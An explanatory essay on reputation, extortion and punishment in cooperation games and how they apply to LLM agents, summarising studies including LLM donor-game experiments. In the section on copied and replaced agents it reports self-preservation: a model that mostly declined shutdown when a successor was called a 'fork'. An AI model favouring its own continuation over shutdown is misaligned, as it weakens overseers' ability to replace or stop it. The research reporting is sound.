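In this simple model, if the benefit is 3 and the cost 1, donors must know a partner's record more than a third of the time. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* studied a version with graded reputations and graded amounts of help, and found that missing information mainly affected how the population settled, not the overall conclusion.

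Image scoring is flawed because an agent lowers its own score when it refuses to help a known cheat. Reciprocators therefore lose reputation for punishing exploiters, while agents that help everyone never lower their scores. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, explain that while nobody cheats, indiscriminate helpers earn as much as image scorers and can spread. Exploiters can invade once these helpers have taken over.

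The usual solution is to judge a refusal by whom the donor refused. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight norms of this kind, known as the "leading eight", that can keep cooperation stable. Under all eight, helping a good recipient counts as good and refusing one counts as bad. They differ over how to treat bad recipients.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on who is good. Suppose instead that one observer wrongly believes a mill cheated, and another knows it didn't. When a bakery refuses to help the mill, the first observer approves and the second disapproves. They now disagree about the bakery too, and will later disagree about whoever deals with it.

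*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations of this in populations of 50 agents, who observed 90 percent of interactions and misread 5 percent of those. The benefit was five times the cost, so the simple condition required agents to know a partner's record only 20 percent of the time. Even so, five of the eight norms sustained no cooperation when agents following them competed with agents that always helped and agents that never did. One of the five, stern judging, had been especially successful with public information, but in these simulations the reputations it assigned became random.

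The most successful norm, consistent standing, prevailed 89 percent of the time, but average cooperation still rarely exceeded 65 percent. Four of the other norms could benefit exploiters by giving them a good reputation for refusing to help each other. In populations with equal numbers of norm-followers, unconditional helpers and exploiters, the norm-followers considered 31 to 50 percent of exploiters good.

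Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that graded reputations can keep cooperation stable where simple good-or-bad ratings fail. According to *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), a news report on the simulations with 50 agents, the team also had some numerical evidence that communication between agents reduces errors and increases cooperation. For AI agents, skill at reconciling conflicting reports may therefore matter more than access to additional reports.

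### What exploiters gain from knowing their partners

An exploiter can use the same skills to pick out easy targets. Suppose some cooperators are reciprocators and others cooperate unconditionally. Over an average relationship of five rounds, an exploiter earns 9 points by cheating a reciprocator, 15 by cooperating with it, and 25 by cheating an unconditional cooperator. An exploiter that can tell the two apart will therefore cheat only the unconditional cooperators.

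| Share of easy targets | Exploiter, can't tell | Exploiter, can tell | Exploiter's gain | Average cooperator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 15 | 17.5 | +2.5 | −3.75 |
| **50%** | 17 | 20 | +3 | +5.5 |

If half the cooperators are unconditional and the rest are reciprocators, an exploiter that can't tell them apart does best by cheating everyone. Giving it the ability to tell them apart makes it deal honestly with reciprocators, whose earnings rise from 4 points to 15, so cooperators gain more on average than the exploiter does. If only a quarter are unconditional, the exploiter already deals honestly with everyone because it might be facing a reciprocator. The ability then lets it cheat the unconditional cooperators, who lose all 15 points. The exploiter's best strategy without the ability changes when unconditional cooperators make up 37.5 percent of all cooperators.

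Many AI agents may be easy to exploit. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Fontana and others that earlier language models forgave more and retaliated less than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Exploiters can also extort agents that reciprocate, or abandon an identity that has a bad reputation.

### Simulations with LLM agents

Agents run by large language models (LLMs) can read a record and decide how to use it. Vallinder and Hughes had twelve such agents at a time play a donor game for twelve rounds. Each agent started with 10 units, and recipients received twice what donors gave up. No two agents met twice. Each donor saw the recipient's last donation, the last donation made by the agent who had received it, and so on for up to three steps. The richest half of each generation survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

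Over ten generations, average wealth rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of its resources in the successful runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two. When donors saw only one step of history instead of three, Claude's improvement shrank and Gemini's disappeared, which suggests that some agents used information about their partners' partners.

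The donation experiment doesn't establish why donations grew. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so generosity might have increased without selection for it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to address it. The donation experiment also can't show how much exploiters gain from access to records, because every agent in a run used the same model and none had instructions to exploit.

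Tewolde and colleagues compared recognition with reputation using six models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. All the models except GPT-4o were newer than those in the donor game. After each round, play continued with probability 0.8, and agents could see the last three rounds. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Condition | Average payoff |
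|---|---|
| **Single round** | 0.07 |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 |
| **New partners, with their own past moves visible** | 0.32 |
| **New partners, with their past partners' moves visible too** | 0.23 |

All of these forms of repeated play can support full cooperation in theory, but the models used direct experience much better than records. Results were worse with extra history, the reverse of what Vallinder and Hughes found. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so they did little to reward good records. Repeated play with the same partner did well when better-scoring models could spread through the population, with its average payoff rising to 0.99.

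Gossip worked better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where recipients in a donation game could post public comments about donors. Without gossip, agents built on six of eight models never cooperated; with it, cooperation ranged from 60 to 100 percent. Comments in ordinary language also worked better than a bare 1 or 0, especially when the agents had no agreed meaning for the numbers.

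In the same experiment, agents gradually stopped helping an exploiter that always defected. Zhu and colleagues also added a pair of exploiters that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair, partly because they checked gossip against their own experience.

This is some of the best evidence that a reputational skill favors cooperators, since both sides could gossip. But it doesn't show whether the skill favors them on the gap reading, which compares each side's earnings with and without the skill. If nobody cooperates without gossip, an exploiter has nobody to exploit until gossip is possible. Gossip may therefore raise the exploiter's earnings too, by creating trust that the exploiter can abuse before others find out.

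### Copied and replaced agents

All these models assume that an agent cares what happens to it later. Suppose a bakery and a mill have a 90 percent chance of trading again after each deal, but the mill replaces its agent half the time. If the mill's agent cares only about its own earnings, it faces a continuation probability of 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5. It will cheat, even though the two businesses can expect to make ten deals.

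Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that LLM agents lack the lasting identity that reputation systems rely on. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that an agent that can be copied or branched may have no unique future self and may see no special connection to later versions of itself. If so, the threat of a bad reputation would apply to somebody else.

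To see how current models treat such cases, Perrault and Wilder told them they had to earn credits to pay for their own upkeep. In one test, a model could earn the single credit it needed to keep running, or shut down so that another instance received 10,000 credits. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted the shutdown when the prompt called the other instance its "own continuation", but almost never when the prompt called it a "fork". The prompts described both as having the same weights and context, so the label alone can apparently change how much this model favors a successor.

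The researchers also told the models that future partners would see their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous with credits and with the tasks they preferred. Claude Fable 5.1, which already valued most other models' credits as highly as its own, barely changed. Reputation thus made the most difference to models that were cooperating partly to get something in return. Perrault and Wilder warn that the results may not carry over to other settings, because changes in framing can alter the models' behavior dramatically.

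A reputation could instead attach to the business that runs the agent. The mill's owner will still want customers next year, whichever agent negotiates today, and an agent that faithfully serves the owner would take this into account. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that legal liability, exclusion and the cost of re-entering a market can make an identity last to some degree, even when nobody can perfectly identify who is behind it.

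## How exploiters adapt and how long an advantage lasts

Exploiters respond to skills that work against them, so a skill may favor cooperators when it first appears and stop doing so later. Exploiters have three main responses. They can imitate cooperators, as when a dishonest mill copies a handshake or offers a warranty once it becomes cheap enough. They can discard an identity that has a bad record, which is why the cost of re-entering a market matters: a mill that has ruined its name may try to come back under a new one. Or they can shape what their partners learn, so that a partner trying only to improve its own results ends up giving them more.

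### The price of free identities

*The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population in which agents are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Everyone can see the full record of every name. Each period, newcomers replace some of the agents, and agents occasionally make mistakes. When names are permanent, agents can keep nearly everyone cooperating by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous period. But if new names are free, an agent can cheat and return as a newcomer with a clean record.

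The solution is to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to become one again. Newcomers cooperate, and established agents defect against them with probability *q*. Let α be the share of agents replaced each period. An established agent that cheats another gains 1 point. If it is still around in the next period, it is a newcomer. It then loses 2 points whenever an established agent defects against it, and it misses the chance to gain 1 point from a newcomer itself. If mistakes are rare, cheating doesn't pay when

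(1 − α)[2(1 − α)q + αq] ≥ 1

which simplifies to

q ≥ 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]

The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 when names are permanent.

| Agents replaced each period | How often established agents defect against newcomers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 51% | 0.995 |
| **10%** | 58% | 0.947 |
| **20%** | 69% | 0.889 |

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better than this in a large population with occasional mistakes. Without mistakes, everyone could threaten to defect forever after a single defection, and nobody would defect. But in a large population someone defects by mistake in almost every period, so the threat would destroy cooperation immediately.

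Nobody in this equilibrium deliberately cheats and then changes names, so the loss falls mostly on honest newcomers. On eBay in the 1990s, for instance, a seller might wait for a newcomer's check to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. The loss grows with turnover. If a bakery replaces its AI agent every month and each replacement starts under a new name, its agents will be newcomers much of the time.

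An entry fee would deter cheats without mistreating newcomers, but it is hard to set when some agents are much richer than others. Suppose 10 percent of agents leave each period, and rich agents care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. To keep a rich agent from cheating and paying the fee again, the fee has to be worth about 111 points to a poor agent. A poor agent can expect to earn only about 10 points before it leaves, so it never joins.

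Friedman and Resnick preferred to have an intermediary give each person one permanent pseudonym per market. Blind signatures let the intermediary certify a pseudonym without learning whose it is. Anyone who trades without a certificate then looks suspicious, and honest newcomers no longer have to be penalized for being new. The scheme fails if a cheat can borrow other people's identities. Because AI agents are easy to copy, their certificates would have to belong to a person or business that can't easily be duplicated.

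### Extorting a partner that learns

An exploiter can also keep its name and take advantage of how its partner learns. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied strategies that remember one round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way the last round could have gone. They proved that a player can choose these probabilities so that the two players' long-run average scores always satisfy a fixed linear equation, whatever the other player does. For an extortion strategy, the equation is

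X − P = χ(Y − P)

where *X* is the extortioner's score, *Y* is its partner's, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. With our usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a factor of 3, the extortioner's gain above 1 point is always three times its partner's.

One strategy that does this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner has cheated it, and 7/26 after it has cheated its partner. It never cooperates after mutual defection. Suppose a mill uses this strategy against a bakery that always cooperates, and let *a* be the share of rounds in which both cooperate. In the long run,

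a = (11/13)a + (7/26)(1 − a)

so *a* is 7/11. The mill earns 3 points in those rounds and 5 in the rest, for an average of 3.73. The bakery earns 3 and 0, for an average of 1.91. If the bakery always defected, both would end up with 1. A bakery that cares only about its own score therefore does best by cooperating every time, even though the mill cheats it in more than a third of rounds.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner | Partner that always cooperates | Total |
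|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **3** | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| **5** | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| **Approaching infinity** | 4.33 | 1 | 5.33 |

An extortion factor of 1 is fair, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that enforces it. A very greedy extortioner gives its partner almost no reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson assumed that the same game continues indefinitely. They showed that a partner gains nothing by remembering more rounds than the extortioner, so a better memory doesn't help the bakery escape. Trial and error didn't help either. In ten numerical runs with a factor of 5, a partner that made small changes to raise its own score ended up giving the extortioner its maximum score every time, although Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens.

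A partner that understands the strategy can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner asks for less. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. But refusal works only if the extortioner can change its strategy. If the mill has left a fixed program running, the bakery's refusal just costs both of them money.

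This may matter when people deal with machines. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long enough and people knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

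### Extortion in evolving populations

Extortioners do badly against each other. If both use a factor of 3, each has to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything. They each get 1 point a round, while two tit-for-tat players each get 3. An extortioner surrounded by tit-for-tat players also gets only 1. Among unconditional cooperators, it starts ahead, with 3.73 points to their 3, but loses this advantage once extortioners make up four-ninths of the population, because they meet each other too often.

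*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) reports simulations of populations whose members copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. The simulations mostly used a two-way donation game, a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Extortion did well only in very small populations, of up to about ten agents with the settings used. In a group that small, an agent can spread by outscoring its rivals even if its own score is low.

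In larger populations, extortion can help cooperation get started. Extortioners earn as much as permanent defectors, so they can spread by chance in a population of defectors. The win-stay, lose-shift strategy can then displace the extortioners.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that "generous" strategies do much better. A generous player also enforces a linear relation between the scores, but when they fall short of mutual cooperation, it accepts a bigger loss than its partner. There is a limit to how forgiving it can be. In a population of *N* agents, selection can't favor replacing a generous strategy of this type if the partner's loss is at least

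(N + 1)/(2N − 1)

of the generous player's own. With 100 agents this is about 51 percent, so a partner that costs a generous agent 1 point must lose at least half a point itself.

Simulated populations that started with extortionate strategies moved toward generous ones. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed all strategies with a one-round memory, populations spent over 100 times longer near these robust generous strategies than they would by chance. The 51 percent threshold assumes the donation game and weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect which strategies agents copy.

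These results are less reassuring if extortioners rarely deal with each other, which may be true of extortionate mills, since mills sell to bakeries. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion can persist between two separate populations if one adapts more slowly. The faster side adjusts to the slower side's demands, and in one simulation the slower side ended up with over 90 percent of the surplus. A mill that updates its AI agent once a year might therefore be able to extort bakeries whose agents adjust after every deal.

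### When both sides can extort

If learning makes an agent easy to extort, two learners might extort each other. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that this mutual extortion can lead them to cooperate. They trained small neural networks, not language models, to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each for its own reward. The agents faced another learner in half their games and a randomly chosen fixed strategy in the other half. They weren't told which, so they had to work it out during the game.

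Agents trained with either of two learning methods came to cooperate with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps. They first trained an agent against fixed strategies, and it learned to adjust to each partner within a game. They then stopped training this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by exploiting how it adjusted. When two such extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

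Mutual cooperation was worth 1 point a round. The new agent earned about 1.25 against its victim with one learning method and about 0.9 with the other, so extortion earned more than mutual cooperation only with the first method. Some pairs of extortioners trained with that method also fell back into mutual defection.

Cooperation disappeared when agents trained only with other learners, or when they knew from the start who their partner was. Knowing a partner's identity helps reciprocators reward good behavior, but here it removed the need to learn about the partner during the game, and so removed the pressure that had produced cooperation.

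All the learners in this experiment were self-interested, so it shows how exploiters can come to cooperate with each other but does not test whether cooperators would gain more than exploiters from being able to learn. When only one side could extort, that side took the larger share. Learning during a game therefore looks more promising if everyone can do it than if only cooperators can. Weis and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to large AI models, which also adapt to what they read, but they tested it only on the prisoner's dilemma.

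### Why no strategy stays on top

Cooperation can collapse even if exploiters learn nothing new. A 1987 *Nature* article by Boyd and Lorberbaum, cited in *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014), reports that no pure strategy (one that never chooses its moves at random) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

If nobody makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players and can spread by chance, just as indiscriminate helpers can among image scorers. Defectors can then invade once enough cooperators are unconditional. In the earlier example of five-round relationships, this meant more than 37.5 percent of cooperators.

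Newcomers that do exactly as well as the existing population are called neutral mutants. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves a general version of this result. If relationships are likely enough to continue and individual and collective interests conflict, every equilibrium has some neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage.

The same process can restore cooperation. Their follow-up, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives an example that starts with a population of permanent defectors. A suspicious form of tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, does as well as the defectors, so it can spread among them by chance. A strategy that cooperates for two rounds before it starts copying can then invade, because suspicious players copy its first move and both sides cooperate from the second round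 on. With our payoffs and five-round relationships, this strategy can invade once suspicious players make up about a fifth of the population.

The follow-up also simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 agents, with no fixed limit on how complex strategies could become. Cooperation still rose and collapsed in cycles. The paper concludes that smarter strategies may do little to stop the cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how agents explore new strategies.

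Stewart and Plotkin showed that selection never favors replacing a robust generous strategy, but neutral mutants can replace it by chance. A population may therefore cooperate most of the time but not permanently. A skill that made the cooperative periods longer could be valuable even if no skill can prevent collapse forever.

In practice, cooperators may drop their defenses faster than these models imply. A bakery that hasn't met a cheat in years has little reason to keep paying for checks on its suppliers. If checks cost anything, bakeries that skip them earn slightly more while exploiters are rare. Selection then favors unconditional cooperators, and exploiters can return sooner.

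### What makes an advantage last

An advantage based on a signal lasts longest if imitators can't avoid the signal's cost. For example, dishonest flour mills can start offering warranties once better claims handling makes warranties cheap enough. But if a mill could reduce claims only by shipping good flour, it would have to stop cheating to afford the warranty. By contrast, a secret handshake protects cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma only until exploiters learn it.

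Persistent identity makes cooperators' advantage last because exploiters can't escape their records. This works especially well if the record belongs to the business as well as its current agent, so that the business can't clear it by replacing the agent. But cooperators lose this protection if they stop checking the records, even if the records are perfect.

Defenders also need to learn quickly relative to exploiters. Suppose dishonest mills invent a new trick every ten weeks and bakeries take three weeks to detect and block each one. The mills can then profit from a trick 30 percent of the time. If better AI makes both sides twice as fast, the mills invent a trick every five weeks and each one works for a week and a half, so they still profit 30 percent of the time. Bakeries gain only if they speed up more than the mills do, perhaps by warning each other about new tricks.

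But fast learning can also make a bakery easier to extort, so it should be quick to notice how a mill is cheating it but slow to accept worse terms. *Outlearning extortioners* argues for "unbending" strategies, which its subtitle says can foster fairness and cooperation. Suppose the bakery plays tit-for-tat against a mill with an extortion factor of 3. Both get 1 point a round, so a mill that can learn has a reason to start cooperating, which would give both of them 3. By holding out, the bakery gets 0.91 points a round less than it would by giving in until the mill changes, and 1.09 more afterward. It therefore comes out ahead if the relationship lasts at least 83 percent as long after the mill starts cooperating as it did before. If the mill never changes, the bakery would have done better to accept its terms.

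## Punishment in laboratory experiments with people

A bakery that plays tit-for-tat punishes a dishonest mill by refusing to cooperate with it. This works less well in a group. Suppose four bakeries share the cost of a laboratory that tests their flour, and one stops paying. If another stops paying in protest, the laboratory does fewer tests for all four, including the two that are still paying.

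The group may therefore want a way to punish one member without hurting the rest, such as a fine. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course calls this skill sanctioning and counts it as dual-use. Economists have long run laboratory games in which people can punish each other, and these have produced a good deal of evidence about whom the skill helps.

### The public goods game

In the usual version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever contributed it. A player who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns

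20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributions)

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, for a loss of 0.6. But the other three players gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 together, so the group gains 0.6. The table shows what happens when players contribute either everything or nothing.

| Who contributes | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | – | 20 | 80 |
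| **Three of four** | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| **Everybody** | 32 | – | 128 |

A free rider is a player who contributes little or nothing while others contribute. If one of the three contributors withdraws their 20 tokens in protest, the free rider loses 8 tokens, but so does each of the other two contributors.

Experimenters often add a second stage, in which players see what everyone contributed and can assign punishment points to each other. In the simplest version, a point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. A free rider among three contributors earns 12 tokens more than they would by contributing, so five points are enough to make free riding unprofitable. If each contributor assigns two points, the free rider's earnings fall to 26 tokens and each contributor's to 22.

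A selfish player would assign no points in the last round, because doing so costs money and can no longer change what the target does. Even in earlier rounds, each contributor would prefer that the other two punish. Economists call it altruistic punishment when somebody pays to punish a free rider anyway.

### How punishment raises contributions

In Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), 112 students in Zurich played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The price of punishment differed from the one above. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 percent, and the cost to the punisher rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new random group every round. The software hid who had contributed what in earlier rounds, so nobody could build a reputation.

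| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **New groups, all rounds** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **New groups, last round** | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Same group, all rounds** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| **Same group, last round** | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round in fixed groups, 82.5 percent of students contributed everything when they could punish each other, while 53 percent of the same students contributed nothing when they couldn't. Students who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the rest of their group received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two-thirds of their earnings as a result. In fixed groups, students who were punished for giving less than the maximum contributed more in the next round 89 percent of the time.

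Fehr and Gächter also compared what free riders earned with and without punishment, which is close to the comparison the gap reading requires. They defined free riders as students who contributed nothing in more than half of the rounds without punishment. With punishment, these students earned 24 percent less in changing groups and 16 percent less in fixed ones.

Free riders lost more from punishment than the groups gained. In changing groups, average earnings were higher with punishment only in the last two rounds, by around 10 percent. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20 percent more by the end. Punishment clearly hurt free riders, but over only ten rounds it may not have made the average cooperator in a changing group any richer.

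Fehr and Gächter's 1999 working paper on the same experiment suggests that people paid to punish strangers they would probably never meet again because they were angry. It reports that free riding caused strong negative emotions among cooperators, which were stronger the less the free rider gave. Anger can make a threat of punishment credible, because a free rider can't count on an angry person to save money by not punishing.

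### Antisocial punishment

Nothing in the rules stops free riders from punishing contributors. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, examined how often this happens. They ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen participant pools, almost all from different countries. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in a fixed group of four. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and nobody learned who had punished them.

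They defined antisocial punishment as punishing somebody who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. This broad definition includes punishment between two free riders who both gave nothing, although some of these players may have hoped to get the other to give more.

Free riders received fairly similar punishment everywhere, but antisocial punishment, which targets people who gave as much as the punisher or more, varied widely. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat. In some cities, it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. The table shows average contributions in seven of the cities, ordered from least to most antisocial punishment.

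| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| **Copenhagen** | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| **Dnipropetrovsk** | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| **Samara** | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Students in Muscat and Dnipropetrovsk contributed slightly more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, so being less cooperative in general doesn't by itself explain why they contributed less once punishment was possible. Across all sixteen cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90. In five cities, punishment had no statistically significant effect on contributions.

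Punishment worked in Boston because it made free riding unprofitable. Students spent 2.74 tokens on average to punish somebody who had given 11 to 20 tokens less than they had. A player who gave nothing while the other three gave everything could therefore expect to receive about 8 punishment points and lose about 25 tokens, twice what they gained by free riding. Where contributors also get punished, a free rider has less reason to start contributing. In cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors did respond less to the points they received.

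Herrmann and colleagues also compared individual groups. A one-point increase in a group's average antisocial punishment was associated with contributions 2.2 tokens lower, or 1.3 tokens lower after adjusting for differences between cities. A one-point increase in the punishment of free riders was associated with contributions only about half a token higher. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect the effect of contributions on punishment. Participants in cities with more antisocial punishment also contributed less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been able to use it.

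### Why people punish contributors

Revenge is probably the most common reason for antisocial punishment. People who had been punished more heavily in one round did more of it in the next, and the effect was highly significant in seven of the sixteen cities. Since they didn't know who had punished them, they presumably guessed that it was the high contributors. Fehr and Gächter had already suggested that the few cases in Zurich were due to revenge, mistakes, or preemptive attacks by free riders who expected punishment.

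Some people may also care more about being ahead than about how much they earn. Each punishment point reduces the target's earnings by three times as much as the punisher's, so punishing is a cheap way to get ahead of someone. *Explaining Antisocial Punishment* notes that the findings have led some researchers to take spite and extreme competitiveness more seriously as human motives. Herrmann and colleagues add that people may resent a generous player for making them look bad, distrust anyone who seems too generous, or punish anyone who departs from the group's usual behavior.

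None of these motives alone explains why Athens differs from Boston. The study found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries whose citizens were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China scores poorly on measures of democracy yet has relatively little antisocial punishment. It is hard to tell which national differences matter, because the study covered only sixteen cities and many of the differences occur together.

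### Whether punishment is worth its cost

Higher contributions don't always make a group richer. Each extra token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's earnings, while each punishment point destroys 4, because the punisher loses 1 and the target loses 3. If *m* is the average number of points a player assigns per round, punishment pays for itself when

m < 0.15 × (rise in average contribution)

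In Boston, where contributions rose by 8.7 tokens, the limit is 1.3 points per player per round. In Dnipropetrovsk, it is about one point every 22 rounds. In Athens, contributions fell, so every point was a pure loss.

The length of the game matters because punishment costs a group tokens early and benefits it later. Suppose three contributors assign two points each to a free rider, which costs the group 24 tokens. If the free rider then contributes everything, the group gains 12 tokens a round and breaks even after two rounds. But if the free rider holds out through five rounds of this punishment, the group needs ten rounds of full cooperation to recover, and most of these experiments had fewer than ten rounds left after the first few. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) tested this by comparing games of ten rounds with games of fifty. In the longer games, groups that could punish earned more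 than groups that couldn't, because contributions stayed high and people rarely had to punish anyone.

Punishment looks less useful between two people, who can already punish each other by refusing to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that also let players pay to hurt their partner, this option increased cooperation but not average earnings. The people who earned the most tended to punish the least. Punishing may not have caused the lower earnings, since someone with an uncooperative partner both earns less and has more reason to punish.

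Retaliation makes punishment more expensive. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) let players punish those who had just punished them. Some did, and cooperators became less willing to punish free riders in the first place. If a punisher gets back *r* points for each one it assigns, the real price of a point is

1 + 3r

so it rises from 1 token to 2.5 if half the points come back. An exploiter doesn't have to retaliate every time to benefit from this, as long as cooperators expect that it might.

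Free riders can also do a lot of damage when there are more of them. Suppose a group has two contributors, who earn 16 tokens each, and two free riders, who earn 36 each. If each contributor assigns two points to each free rider, the contributors drop to 12 and the free riders to 24. If the free riders do the same in return, the contributors end up with nothing and the free riders with 20. Dafoe and colleagues argued that equal gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. Here they do in the sense that the free riders are still 20 tokens ahead, but everybody has lost 16.

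### Letting people choose the rules

In an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), players chose each round between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that allowed neither. Most avoided the sanctioning group at first, but about 93 percent had joined it by the final rounds, according to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

This result gives some support to the selection reading, since people left the group where free riders did best. It shows that sanctions can attract people where contributors do most of the punishing, but the result might be different in a city where contributors are often punished.

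Antisocial punishment could also survive selection. Earlier evolutionary models often assumed that only cooperators punish and that they punish only free riders. Rand and Nowak (2011) dropped this assumption in a public goods game that players could decline to join in return for a small fixed payoff. Without punishment, cooperators, free riders and players who stay out tend to replace each other in a cycle. Free riders do well among cooperators, those who stay out do well among free riders, and cooperators do well once most others have stayed out.

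Each type therefore gains by punishing the type about to replace it, so those who stay out gain by punishing cooperators. When Rand and Nowak let every type punish every other, substantial antisocial punishment evolved and punishment no longer increased cooperation. On this account, people punish mainly to protect themselves from competitors, and altruistic punishment is the special case in which the competitors are free riders.

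### When the ability to punish favors cooperators

Let *f* be the number of points that a free rider receives from the rest of a group of four, and let *a* be the number it would receive if it contributed everything. If each point takes away *k* tokens and the other three contribute everything, free riding doesn't pay when

k(f − a) > 12

When *k* is 3, a free rider does better to contribute only if free riders receive over 4 more punishment points than contributors. This is true if free riders receive 6 points and contributors receive 1, but not if contributors receive 3, even though free riders still receive 6.

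Making punishment more effective means raising *k*. If *k* were only 1, three contributors would have to spend 4 tokens each to cancel a free rider's gain. That would leave them with 20 tokens, the same as if nobody had contributed. But raising *k* helps only if *f* is larger than *a*. Where contributors receive more punishment points than free riders, stronger punishment gives people even more reason not to contribute. A skill that only makes punishment hurt more therefore strengthens whatever pattern of punishment already exists.

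Better information about who contributed makes *f* − *a* larger, as long as people want to punish free riders. If nobody can see individual contributions, people assign points to free riders and contributors alike, and no value of *k* is high enough. Retaliation makes *f* − *a* smaller, because cooperators who fear it assign fewer points to free riders. Hiding who assigned the points makes targeted retaliation harder, but the blind revenge in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment suggests that people still take revenge on somebody.

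Shared norms affect both *f* and *a*. Contributors are safest where nearly everybody agrees that free riders deserve punishment and contributors don't. By this reasoning, skill at establishing who did what is a better candidate for asymmetric benefit than skill at imposing penalties. But in a group that resents contributors, accurate information would help people find and punish them.

### Sanctions among AI agents

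Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the 2006 experiment for LLM agents. Seven agents, all using the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, they chose whether to join a group with sanctions and how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. Those who joined could then reward or punish other members. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from the recipient. The agents saw what others had done in recent rounds, but the experimenters shuffled the agents' names every round and didn't let them talk. The prompts gave them no goal.

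Full cooperation was worth 52 tokens a round to each agent, and universal free riding 40.

| | Average contribution | Average earnings | Rounds in sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People (2006 experiment)** | 18.3 | – | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
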